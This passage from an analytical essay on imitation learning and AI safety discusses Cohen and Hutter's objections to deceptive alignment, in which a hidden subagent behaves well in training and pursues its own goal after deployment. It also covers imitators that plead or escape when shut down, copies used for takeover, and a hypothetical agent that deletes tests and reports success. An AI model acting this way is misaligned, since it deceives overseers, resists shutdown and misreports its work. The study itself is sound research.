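A network might also copy the person throughout training because copying serves some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this possibility, called deceptive alignment, in 2019. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators, the network contains a subagent, a part that pursues its own goal. The subagent knows that it is inside a program on Earth and that training changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, whenever the network predicts a person badly. It therefore makes the network predict well during training, so that its goal survives, and acts on that goal once people put the network to use. Tests that resemble training can't distinguish this network from an imitator with no hidden goal.

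Cohen and Hutter first object that the original examples describe agents trained by reinforcement learning. They report that Hubinger thinks the argument applies to every kind of machine learning, including imitation, but they think examples about one kind of algorithm are poor evidence about another.

They then question the subagent's beliefs. Training keeps a subagent only if it helps the network make its current prediction, which doesn't require thinking about anything that happens after the next parameter update. The subagent also doesn't need to regard the network before and after an update as the same self, with a future worth protecting. Planning programs work without a concept of self. A subagent with all these beliefs is possible, but it is more complex than Hubinger and colleagues suggest, and so less likely to arise.

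Their last objection is that the subagent could not stop training from removing it. For the network to predict people well, some part of it must work out what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter call this part the subimitator. During training, the subagent only approves the subimitator's answer every time, which is a trivial task. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use, such as identifying exceptions. The subagent can't prevent this because its only useful choice is to approve, and a single choice can't control the updates to many parameters.

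Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to gradually disappear if it shares parameters with the subimitator. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its trainers stop giving it recordings, it gradually gets worse at recognizing artists, because training on pictures keeps changing the same parameters.

They add that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. Another difficulty arises if the subagent's rule is to approve the subimitator's answer until a certain date. If all the training data come from before that date, this rule gives exactly the same predictions as one that always approves. Training on prediction error changes a parameter only if a small change to it would alter a prediction, so it may leave the part of the rule that contains the date intact. That part disappears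 only if its parameters are repurposed during training or if the training method penalizes unused complexity. In a very large network with spare capacity, this could take a long time.

The same fact makes such a rule unlikely to develop, since training gives it no advantage over copying the person. Cohen and Hutter's objections therefore make deceptive alignment look less likely in a pure imitator than in a system rewarded for results, where skilled planning is useful. But the objections don't include a test for it.

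### What a faithful copy could still do

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, they have shown only that an imitator is unlikely to take total control and cause or allow extinction. People lie, steal, blackmail each other and overthrow governments, and a faithful copy of a person would do these things as often as that person would in the same circumstances.

How often perfect copies of a person do serious harm may depend on how many there are and how fast they work. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions a day and does serious harm in one decision out of 10,000. On average, they do harm once every 100 days. A thousand perfect copies, each working ten times as fast, make a million decisions a day and do harm about 100 times a day. People usually have time to notice someone's misconduct and respond, but they may not if the copies work much faster than people do. Whether the copies would restrain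 or encourage each other is a separate question.

The premise that nobody has ever controlled humanity is also weak evidence about what people would do if they had the chance, because nobody has ever had it. An imitator that works faster than any person, or runs as millions of copies, might have that chance. Defenders can reply that people normally gain power gradually, and that many lose interest in getting more once they are comfortable, so a good copy would stop well short of world domination. Many people do stop, but some rulers kept seizing power for as long as they could.

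The premise that very few people would accept extinction is therefore the more important one. It is easy to believe, since extinction would kill the person's family and friends and leave nobody to admire the person. But someone who rejects extinction might still accept a permanent dictatorship, in which everyone survives.

The people who operate the copies could also be dangerous. When a commenter asked how anyone would keep billions of imitators under control, Cohen pointed out that the operators could reward or punish them almost for free, choose what information each one received and watch everything they did. He called this "a dictator's dream" and meant it as a reason to expect that people could stay in charge, but an operator who wanted to be a dictator could use the same control just as effectively.

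### Situations the person never faced

A copy can fail in an unfamiliar situation by doing something the person wouldn't do. It can also fail by accurately copying the person when the person would behave badly. Designers can reduce the first kind of failure by asking the person or collecting more data, but more accurate copying doesn't help with the second.

For example, an accountant may have handled one small company's money honestly for twenty years, and a copy of the accountant may then control a million companies' accounts with nobody checking its work. The accountant's record can't show whether the accountant was honest on principle or because auditors came every year. The accountant may not know either. An interview might not settle it, since Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations didn't beat the average at predicting behavior with real money.

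A person who is copied has never faced the situation of being a copy. A commenter on Cohen's proposal to imitate a household of people at a computer asked what would happen if an imitator realized that its childhood memories were made up. It might panic, as a person might, or develop ambitions of its own if it managed other imitators. Cohen agreed that if strange observations would lead real people to suspect that they were simulations, a good copy would suspect it too. He didn't expect this to kill everyone, provided the people in the household were well adjusted, and considered it a minor worry compared with the usual risks of advanced AI. He judged the risk by asking whether the real people would try to take over the world when called in to choose the next action.

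Most people want to go on living, so an imitator that acts as the person would if they were about to be switched off might plead, bargain or try to escape. An imitator that has learned only how someone does their job could instead follow the example of people who stop work every day when a manager tells them to. The copy's response depends on how it interprets the instruction to stop, and designers can make it more likely to comply by training it on many recordings of people stopping when told to.

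### Whom to copy

"Very few humans" would accept extinction, but the person copied could be one of them. If one person in 10,000 would accept it, the chance is 0.01% for someone chosen at random. The chance may be higher for a volunteer who badly wants thousands of powerful copies of themselves.

Designers can choose to copy someone whose behavior they know well, but they can't choose an inferred goal this way. They might look for a person who has held power and given it up, who admits mistakes, and who has accepted being overruled. Even a long record of good conduct shows only how the person handled the temptations they faced. Copying a group whose members check each other's work would partly protect against one person's bad decisions, as long as the system also copies the checking.

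Pretraining a language model doesn't involve a choice of this kind, and its pool of writers includes swindlers, propagandists and novelists who write murderous characters. A model that copies this pool accurately will sometimes continue a text as one of them would, and which writer it imitates depends on the text it is given. Cohen and Hutter's argument still applies in part, since no writer in the pool has taken over the world, but a designer can't be sure the writers are trustworthy.

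### Testing the argument on language models

Current AI agents are not pure imitators, so their behavior doesn't test the argument directly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of today's most advanced language models as agents that developers first trained only to predict text and then trained for reward.

Suppose such an agent tells its user that a program passed every test when it had deleted the tests. It may have learned this from people, who also cover up bad work, or equally from reward training, if deleting the tests earned a high score. The incident fits both explanations. Similarly, millions of conversations without an attempt to seize power don't confirm Cohen and Hutter's claim, because reward training may have produced the agent's good behavior.

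Comparing the pretrained model with the same model after further training is more informative. If the pretrained model deceives people in 10% of trials and the further-trained model does so in 30%, the further training probably caused the increase. To tell whether the 10% reflects accurate copying, researchers would also need to know how often people deceive others in the same situation. If people also do so in 10% of trials, the copy may be accurate and the problem is with the people. If they do so in only 2%, the model is a poor copy or is copying the wrong people.

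The wording of the test can affect the result. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so researchers have to describe the situation in writing. A prompt about an AI that learns it will be replaced reads like the opening of a thriller, and a model that responds with sabotage may be accurately predicting what a novelist would write. A prompt that looks like an ordinary office record tests something closer to how people behave at work.

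Low rates of power-seeking also need careful interpretation. A pretrained model that never gains power in a simulated company may have no tendency to seek it, or it may just lose track of the task after a few steps. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by giving the model a harmless task of equal length and difficulty. They also need to know what text the model was trained on. Much recent text on the internet comes from reward-trained AI systems, so a new model may have learned to imitate them even if it has had no reward training itself.

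## How small copying errors grow, and what asking the person prevents

An imitator learns from situations the person got into, but it has to act in situations it gets into itself. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so a recording of their driving contains almost no examples of steering back from the edge. A car trained on this recording may steer very well in the middle of the lane, but once a small error takes it toward the edge, its next error is likely to be larger.

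An imitator with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Whether this matters depends on what happens after the first error.

### The worst case

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed an imitator that differs from the person in a fraction ε of the situations the person encounters. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then over T steps

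imitator's total cost ≤ person's total cost + T²ε.

The horizon T appears twice because the imitator has T chances to make its first error, and that error can put it off course for up to T steps. Suppose the imitator errs on 0.1% of steps while on the person's path and never returns to that path after an error. It then averages 4.9 steps off course in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. An imitator that returned to the path immediately would average only 0.1 and 0.2 steps off course.

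*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that on some tasks, a copy's total error grows with the square of the number of steps. Arguing that an accurate copy of a person is safe therefore requires showing that it is accurate in the situations it creates, which low error on the person's own record doesn't establish.

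### Correcting the imitator along the way

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects the missing examples:

1. The person does the task, and the imitator trains on the record.
2. The imitator does the task, and the person says what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain the imitator.
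4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the version that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the person can make some of the decisions, because a poorly trained imitator may get into situations a better one would never reach.

The extra loss is now at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the imitator itself reaches and u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the person takes over afterwards. With an error rate of 1%, 100 steps and u = 3, this bound is 3, whereas Ross and Bagnell's formula gives 100. If a driver can always get back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is. But u can be as large as T if one wrong turn can send the car off a cliff, and then the new bound is no better than Ross and Bagnell's.

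Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. Collecting the data is harder when crashes are real. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) note that most remedies of this kind need either an expert who can respond to the learner or repeated trials in a simulator. They consider these requirements often too expensive, if not impossible, to meet for safety-critical systems.

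### When a fixed record is enough

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to expect plain cloning to do badly on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic if training uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do, instead of just counting wrong actions. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

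person's reward − imitator's reward ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ)/n.

R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the imitator could learn, and n is the number of recorded runs. With a million possible policies, a thousand runs and δ = 0.05, the imitator loses at most 14% of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, so the maximum loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

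The proof is about whole runs instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the person and the imitator follow the same path. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so a record of the person's runs is enough to estimate it. If the imitator would go wrong in a situation that comes up in 5% of runs, a thousand recorded runs contain about 50 examples of it, and training can correct the mistake. The errors that remain are mostly in situations that come up in few runs. The figure of 37% doesn't apply because it assumes that an error is equally likely at every step.

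The result holds only if the policies that the imitator could learn include the person's actual policy. N must also not grow quickly with the horizon, which usually means that the same parameters govern every step, as in a language model. Finally, the person must always do the same thing in the same situation, which the tea drinker does not. For people whose choices vary, the error generally shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of twice as many. If every step carries a reward, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the horizon. The extra error depends on how much the person's random choices affect the reward, so variation between equally good options doesn't add to it.

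Under these conditions, even a method that can question the person has no general advantage over cloning. Asking can still help if each step has its own parameters. Foster and colleagues also caution that their theory may not account for some practical benefits of asking, for example when no available policy matches the person's. In their experiments with a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's loss, as a share of total reward, stayed the same or fell slightly as the runs got longer.

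A limit of 14% of R is also less reassuring when R is very large. If the rare runs the imitator gets wrong include the ones where people could die, a good average score is weak evidence of safety.

### Steering angles and keystrokes

An imitator can copy a person's key press exactly, but when it copies how far they turn a steering wheel, it will be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct tasks in which disturbances die out by themselves and the person responds smoothly and predictably. Even in these tasks, the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps if its action is also a smooth, predictable function of the current situation.

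The record fits two different systems, and actions that steady one system destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't be imitation. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both caused larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every trained imitator.

These are worst cases. Errors did not grow in Foster and colleagues' walking task, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough, and they find that having the imitator commit to several actions at a time helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. The more favorable theory of discrete actions applies to an imitator that only types.

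### Copying the brake light

An imitator can also predict the person well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The imitator learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly in the recorded data. But when the imitator drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the imitator doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

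The person's previous action can mislead an imitator in the same way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this as a widespread form of the problem. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and stops once at a red light during a 100-second drive. The driver's action changes only twice in 1,000 decisions, once to brake and once to drive on. An imitator that always repeats the previous action would be right 99.8% of the time, but once its car had stopped, it would never move again.

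de Haan and colleagues illustrate the effect with results from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which imitators learned to drive in the realistic video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both imitators had the same architecture, but only one could see the car's recent path.

| | Could see the recent path | Could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
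| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The imitator with more information predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove much worse. The collision counts varied widely, but this imitator did worse on every measure of driving. De Haan and colleagues found a similar effect in the video game Pong when they displayed the previous action on the screen.

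More recordings of the same kind may not help, since the light comes on with the brake in all of them. We can separate the two by changing one without the other, for instance by switching the light on and seeing whether the driver brakes. de Haan and colleagues train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, find the situations where different subsets lead to different actions, and ask the person about those. Their method needed far fewer questions than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) instead steers the imitator toward the real causes by using records of where people looked.

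Systems that infer goals can make the same mistake. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's comparisons relied on irrelevant features, even with many comparisons.

### An imitator that asks before it acts

DAgger lets the imitator go wrong and asks the person afterwards. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for a world that never restarts, where afterwards may be too late. They give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients, because nobody can reboot a relationship with a client. Their imitator works as follows:

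1. The designers list possible models of the person and give each a starting weight. The list could contain every program that runs fast enough, with more weight on shorter programs.
2. Whenever the person acts, the imitator shifts weight toward the models that gave that action a high probability. It learns nothing about the person from its own actions.
3. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, so a smaller α keeps more models.
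4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
5. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person to choose the action.

Suppose the imitator has kept two models of the tea drinker, one that predicts tea on 80% of mornings and one that predicts it on 60%, with coffee on the rest. The imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each drink, so it makes tea on 60% of mornings, makes coffee on 20%, and asks the person on the other 20%. If the 80% model is correct, the person chooses coffee 20% of the time when asked, so coffee is made on 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 24% of mornings, instead of the person's usual 20%.

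The rule matters most for actions that the person would never take. If any kept model gives an action zero probability, the imitator won't take that action without asking. The rule also protects against a model that copies the person perfectly until a certain date and then does something terrible. As long as the correct model is also in the set, the two models' predictions differ on that date, so the imitator leaves the decision to the person.

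### How strong the guarantee is

As long as the correct model remains in the set, an imitator that asks with probability θ makes any action at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the person in control. In the tea example, θ is 0.2 and coffee is exactly 1.2 times as likely. These factors multiply over a run. If the imitator asks with 1% probability at each of 100 steps, any course of events becomes at most 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7 times as likely. An ordinary clone that errs 1% of the time has no such limit. With the imitator, an accident that had a one-in-a-million chance with the person in control would have a chance of at most 2.7 in a million, and anything that was impossible would stay impossible.

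Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks less and less. If A is the number of possible actions and w is the correct model's starting weight, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Since this sum is finite, θ must shrink toward zero, though the questions may never stop. The correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

The imitator was tested on the travel agent with three fussy clients. Each client had four preferences, each with three possible values, so there were 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked the agent an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. After 1,000 steps, the models it still kept gave one combination of restaurant features probabilities from 11% to 44%, so it used the lowest, 11%.

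The general theorem about unlikely events is much weaker than this result suggests. Let p be the probability that an event happens within t steps if the person acts throughout. Let q be its probability with the imitator, counting only cases where the correct model stays in the set. The proof shows that

p ≥ q × exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)).

As p approaches zero, q must too, but extremely slowly. Even with only two actions, 100 steps and the most favorable values of α and w, the formula guarantees that q is below 1% only if p is below about 10^−183. The bound is this loose because the proof has to cover the possibility that, when an unlikely event happens, the imitator also keeps asking questions for far longer than usual. The formula for s is just as loose. For the travel agent, it gives about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight, although the imitator needed only 487 questions. The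 theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible, but it doesn't give a designer a usable number.

### What the guarantee requires

The most serious requirement is that the list include a correct model of the person. The travel agent example met this requirement by construction, but a practical list is unlikely to contain an exact model of a real person. Without one, all the kept models may predict the same wrong action, and the imitator will take it without asking. Cohen and colleagues think it's plausible that a close approximation would be enough if it also makes the bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved this.

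Computation is another obstacle. The travel agent example is easy to compute because the imitator can update its beliefs about each preference separately. A person with 100 independent traits, each with three possible values, would have about 5 × 10^47 possible models, and real traits also interact. The designers must also set α well below the correct model's starting weight without knowing that weight. If α is too high, the imitator may discard the correct model, and if it is too low, the imitator may keep asking for a very long time.

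The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that everyone responds to an action the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it. A client who dislikes dealing with machines would break this assumption. And the person has to be available to answer, which is difficult if the imitator works much faster than they do.

Engineers can approximate the method by training several networks and having the imitator ask the person whenever the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which deferring to the person in this way made imitators more robust. But networks trained on the same record can all make the same mistake. If they have all learned to brake only when the dashboard light is on, none of them will brake for a pedestrian when it is off, and the imitator won't ask because the networks don't disagree.

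### When inferring a reward gives a better copy

Inferring a person's reward in order to imitate them, while keeping the noise model, may help an imitator that has gone off course. If a driving system has inferred that the driver likes the middle of the lane and can predict how steering moves the car, it can work out how to return there even if the driver never had to.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the accuracy of this approach and cloning. The analysis assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the noise model is correct, and that actions have predictable effects. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence between the person's whole runs and the imitator's shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is again the number of recorded runs. Cloning achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, if d numbers are enough to describe the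 policy directly, so the better method is the one with fewer unknown numbers to learn.

A reward function with ten features, such as speed limits and stop signs, might explain all of a driver's routes across a city, while describing the policy directly takes a thousand numbers. The expected divergence from the driver's behavior is roughly d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of recorded runs. With 10,000 runs, that is 0.0005 nats for the inferred reward and 0.05 for cloning. Cloning is better for someone with a simple habit that none of the available reward functions would produce.

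Unlike cloning, inferring a reward also requires knowing how actions lead to new situations, or having a way to try them out. If chance affects what happens after each action, the standard inference method may need more data, because it compares totals over whole runs. A driver who happened to meet many red lights will have an unusually high total for waiting, and the method can partly mistake this bad luck for a preference. Cloning avoids this mistake because it looks only at what the driver chose in each situation.

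Inferring a reward has a second advantage when the designers care about the total reward rather than an exact match. Matching the person's feature totals is then enough, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, provided the reward that matters is among those the method considers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this avoids the exponential growth of errors that Simchowitz and colleagues found, as long as the method can estimate those totals well. The method also needs to know the effects of actions, because Simchowitz and colleagues' negative result covers reward inference without that knowledge. The guaranteed error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, and the guarantee still doesn't cover anything the features leave out.

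## How far an imitator can outperform the person it copies

A perfectly accurate copy performs only as well as the person, so an imitator can do better only by differing from the person. How much better it can do depends on whether we measure the quality of a single decision, speed and cost, breadth of knowledge, or the ability to learn new things.

Speed and cost are the easiest to improve, because a copy doesn't have to work at the person's pace. If a question takes the person ten minutes and the copy ten seconds, the copy can answer sixty questions in the time the person needs for one. Extra speed can also raise quality if there is a reliable way to check answers. Suppose a mathematician's attempts at a proof succeed one time in 100. A copy that makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and a proof-checking program can pick it out. Without a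 checker, the copy is no better than the mathematician at telling which attempts are valid.

### Random slips and systematic errors

Suppose a person answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and the errors are random slips. An imitator that samples from its predicted probabilities is also right 70% of the time, but one that always gives the most probable answer is always right. If the person instead has a misconception and gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the imitator that always gives the most probable answer is always wrong.

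A test usually contains both questions that a person tends to get right and questions they tend to get wrong. Suppose the person answers the first kind correctly 70% of the time and the second kind 30% of the time, and their most probable answer to each question of the second kind is wrong. A copy that always gives the person's most probable answer gets every question of the first kind right and every question of the second kind wrong. If the test has 80 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second, the person averages 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 62 correct answers and the copy gets 80. With 40 of the first kind and 60 of the second, the person averages 46 and the copy gets 40.

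An imitator that always picks the person's most common answer can be right every time, even if the person is usually wrong. If the person is right 30% of the time and spreads their errors evenly over four wrong answers, they give each wrong answer only 17.5% of the time, so the imitator always picks the right one.

Engineers control this with a setting called temperature, or T. The system raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, it gives each answer as often as the person would. At T = 0.5, an answer with a 70% probability rises to 84% if there is only one alternative. Near T = 0, the system almost always gives the most probable answer.

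A low temperature helps only if the person's most frequent choice is their best one. Skalse and Abate found the same condition for goal inference with the Boltzmann model. The condition fails for a tea drinker who likes variety, because coffee is sometimes the better choice and the low-temperature copy never makes it.

Lowering the temperature also weakens the argument that a copy is safe because it acts like the person. Although the person often gives each of the copy's answers, they would practically never give all of them in one run. Their chance of getting 100 questions of the first kind all right is about 3 in 10^16.

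### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested how much a low temperature can improve an imitator's performance. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model trained only to imitate earns a higher average reward than the best of the people it learned from. They trained three models on online chess games, with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data included the written moves and the result of each game, but not the board or the rules. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels of strength.

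At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93%. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a low temperature is necessary for an imitator to outperform the best expert. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied each answer, a perfect imitator at T = 1 earns the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's reward. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote, so when players make different blunders, each blunder is outvoted.

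Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because players rated 1500 lack knowledge that players rated 2000 have, and the vote can't supply it. Players rated 1000, by contrast, resemble players rated 1500 who make random slips. As this explanation predicts, players' moves in common positions varied less in the higher-rated data. The researchers caution that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

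These models imitated many people, whose choices could outvote any one person's habitual mistakes, but a model of one person has no such correction. The theory does cover a single expert who usually plays perfectly and sometimes picks a move at random, but at least some of real players' blunders follow a pattern. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' models of individual chess players predicted those players' blunders better than a general model did. If a player makes the same mistake in a position more often than any other move, a model that copies the player accurately will almost always repeat that mistake at a low temperature.

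### Knowing more than any one source

A model of many people can also contain more knowledge than any one of them has. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes denoising, the majority vote just described, from selection and generalization.

How much an imitator gains from selection depends on who writes about what. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test covering both subjects equally. If each writes 80% of the model's training text on their own subject, the model is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, even at T = 1. If both write equally about both subjects, the model scores 60%, the same as each expert. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, an imitator can surpass both this way only if each tends to write more on the questions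 where they are the better of the two.

Generalization may let a model answer questions that none of its sources could. One person may know where an inventor was born, and another may know which river runs through that town. A model that has learned both facts in a common form might combine them. This is more likely if learning to combine facts is simpler than memorizing each combined answer.

The experiments testing these ideas used networks of made-up facts so that the language model, GPT-2, could not already know the answers. In the denoising experiment, each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature. In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model could reach high accuracy if there were enough experts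 and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

None of this gives a copy of one person any facts the person doesn't know, though the copy might connect facts that the person never thought to connect. But designers usually build such a copy from a general language model, which already knows things the person doesn't. This extra knowledge makes the system more useful but a less accurate copy. It is why the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested gave answers based on facts their human counterparts didn't know.

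### Doing better by inferring the goal

A goal inferrer can make decisions that the person rarely or never makes. If it infers that the person in the first example wants the right answer, it can look the answer up, which corrects the person's misconceptions as well as their slips.

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire showed in 2007 that a system can sometimes be certain of beating the person without knowing exactly what they want. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The designers don't know the weights, but they do know that more of each feature is never bad, so every weight is zero or positive. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights w then define a game in which the system picks a policy π and an opponent picks the weights least favorable to it:

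v = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(person)]

Here μ lists how much of each feature a policy produces. Since the system could always copy the person, v is never negative. If v is positive, the best policy beats the person by at least v under every allowed set of weights.

For example, a driver scores 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for speed. The system can drive cautiously, scoring 0.9 and 0.4, or briskly, scoring 0.6 and 0.9. Each style scores lower than the driver on one feature, so either alone could be worse for someone who cared only about that feature. But if the system drives cautiously on three trips out of four and briskly on the fourth, it averages 0.825 for safety and 0.525 for speed, which is better than the driver by 0.025 whatever the driver's weights are. Abbeel and Ng's method would match the driver's 0.8 and 0.5.

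Syed and Schapire's algorithm approaches this best mixture by repeatedly giving more weight to the features on which the system does worst compared with the person, then computing the best policy for the new weights. The guarantee relies on the designers being right that each feature is good. If they treat speed as good, someone who enjoys driving slowly would be worse off, and the system couldn't learn this preference from their driving record because its assumptions rule it out.

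People can also supply the missing direction by ranking demonstrations. In 2019, Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues trained a reward model on poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The model learns to give the better of any two demonstrations a higher total reward, using the same formula that preference training applies to pairs of answers. A second system then maximizes this reward. If runs that break 10, 20 and 30 bricks are ranked from worst to best in that order, the simplest explanation is that breaking more bricks is better, so breaking 200 would be better than breaking 30.

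One system learned a reward model for each of eight Atari games from demonstrations by a partly trained game-playing program, ranked by score. It beat the best demonstration in seven games, often by more than a factor of two. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the system averaged 221. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero. Ranking poor play correctly doesn't guarantee that a reward model trained only on such play will score good play highly or avoid rewarding something useless.

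### Copying someone who is still learning

A complete copy of a person would also keep learning as the person does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's definition of a policy allows this, but in March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't achieve it in practice.

Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. It starts by playing at random and adjusts its parameters until it plays like an expert. Suppose engineers train a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the program's moves over this whole history, and then freeze the transformer's parameters. Byrnes expects the transformer to be able to play like the program at stages it has observed. But he doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies that weren't in the record, as the original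 program might.

To imitate a network that keeps learning, a frozen transformer would have to work out how millions of weight changes would alter that network. A predictor that could consider every possible computer program would succeed, because one of those programs is the learning program itself. A real transformer can only find the closest match among the functions it can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to know what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run it, and a system that runs it is no longer imitating.

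The argument implies that a language model could copy a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of introductory category theory, since its training data include writing by many people who know the subject. It couldn't reproduce the years of thinking someone would need to build a field that doesn't yet exist.

Byrnes offers another thought experiment in response to the objection that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Engineers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the finished model linear algebra textbooks to read. The ideas in them build on each other, since eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it has a limited number of consecutive steps to build these ideas up from the text. Its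 notes are more text, which it must read with the same weights. By contrast, a student's brain changes over a month of studying the same books, so they can then understand a page that once meant nothing to them.

Defenders of notes think a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that each pass starts from a better understanding than the last. Reinforcement learning could reward it for doing so. The defenders concede that current models are bad at this. The two sides disagree about whether any text could let a network with fixed weights grasp a deep new subject. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when they debated it.

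Researchers have also trained transformers on the learning histories of other programs and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes objects that these transformers improve faster than the original programs, but only to a level those programs had already reached in the training data. A better test would use histories that end while the original program is still improving, then check whether the transformer improves further. One commenter reported a small success of this kind, in which a network trained on 50 steps of a rule for choosing between slot machines kept applying it correctly up to step 100. But the rule only requires keeping a few running totals, which is much simpler than a person's understanding of a field.

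Developers can avoid the problem of fixed weights by collecting a model's successful work every few months and training the next version on it. Byrnes accepts that this would be real learning, but it would come from the retraining and not from having copied how a person learns. He also doubts that a closed group of models could invent useful concepts this way. Retraining a copy of one particular person on its own successes also may not change it the way experience would have changed the person. Recording the person again each year would keep the copy faithful, but the copy would never know more than the person does.

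### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Part of Byrnes's evidence was that language models, despite their success in mathematics, had not produced useful new concepts. Much stronger results have since appeared. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given an unreleased model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63% of the 372 were complete solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. A typical result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI reported that a single AI agent had produced almost all of the results from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

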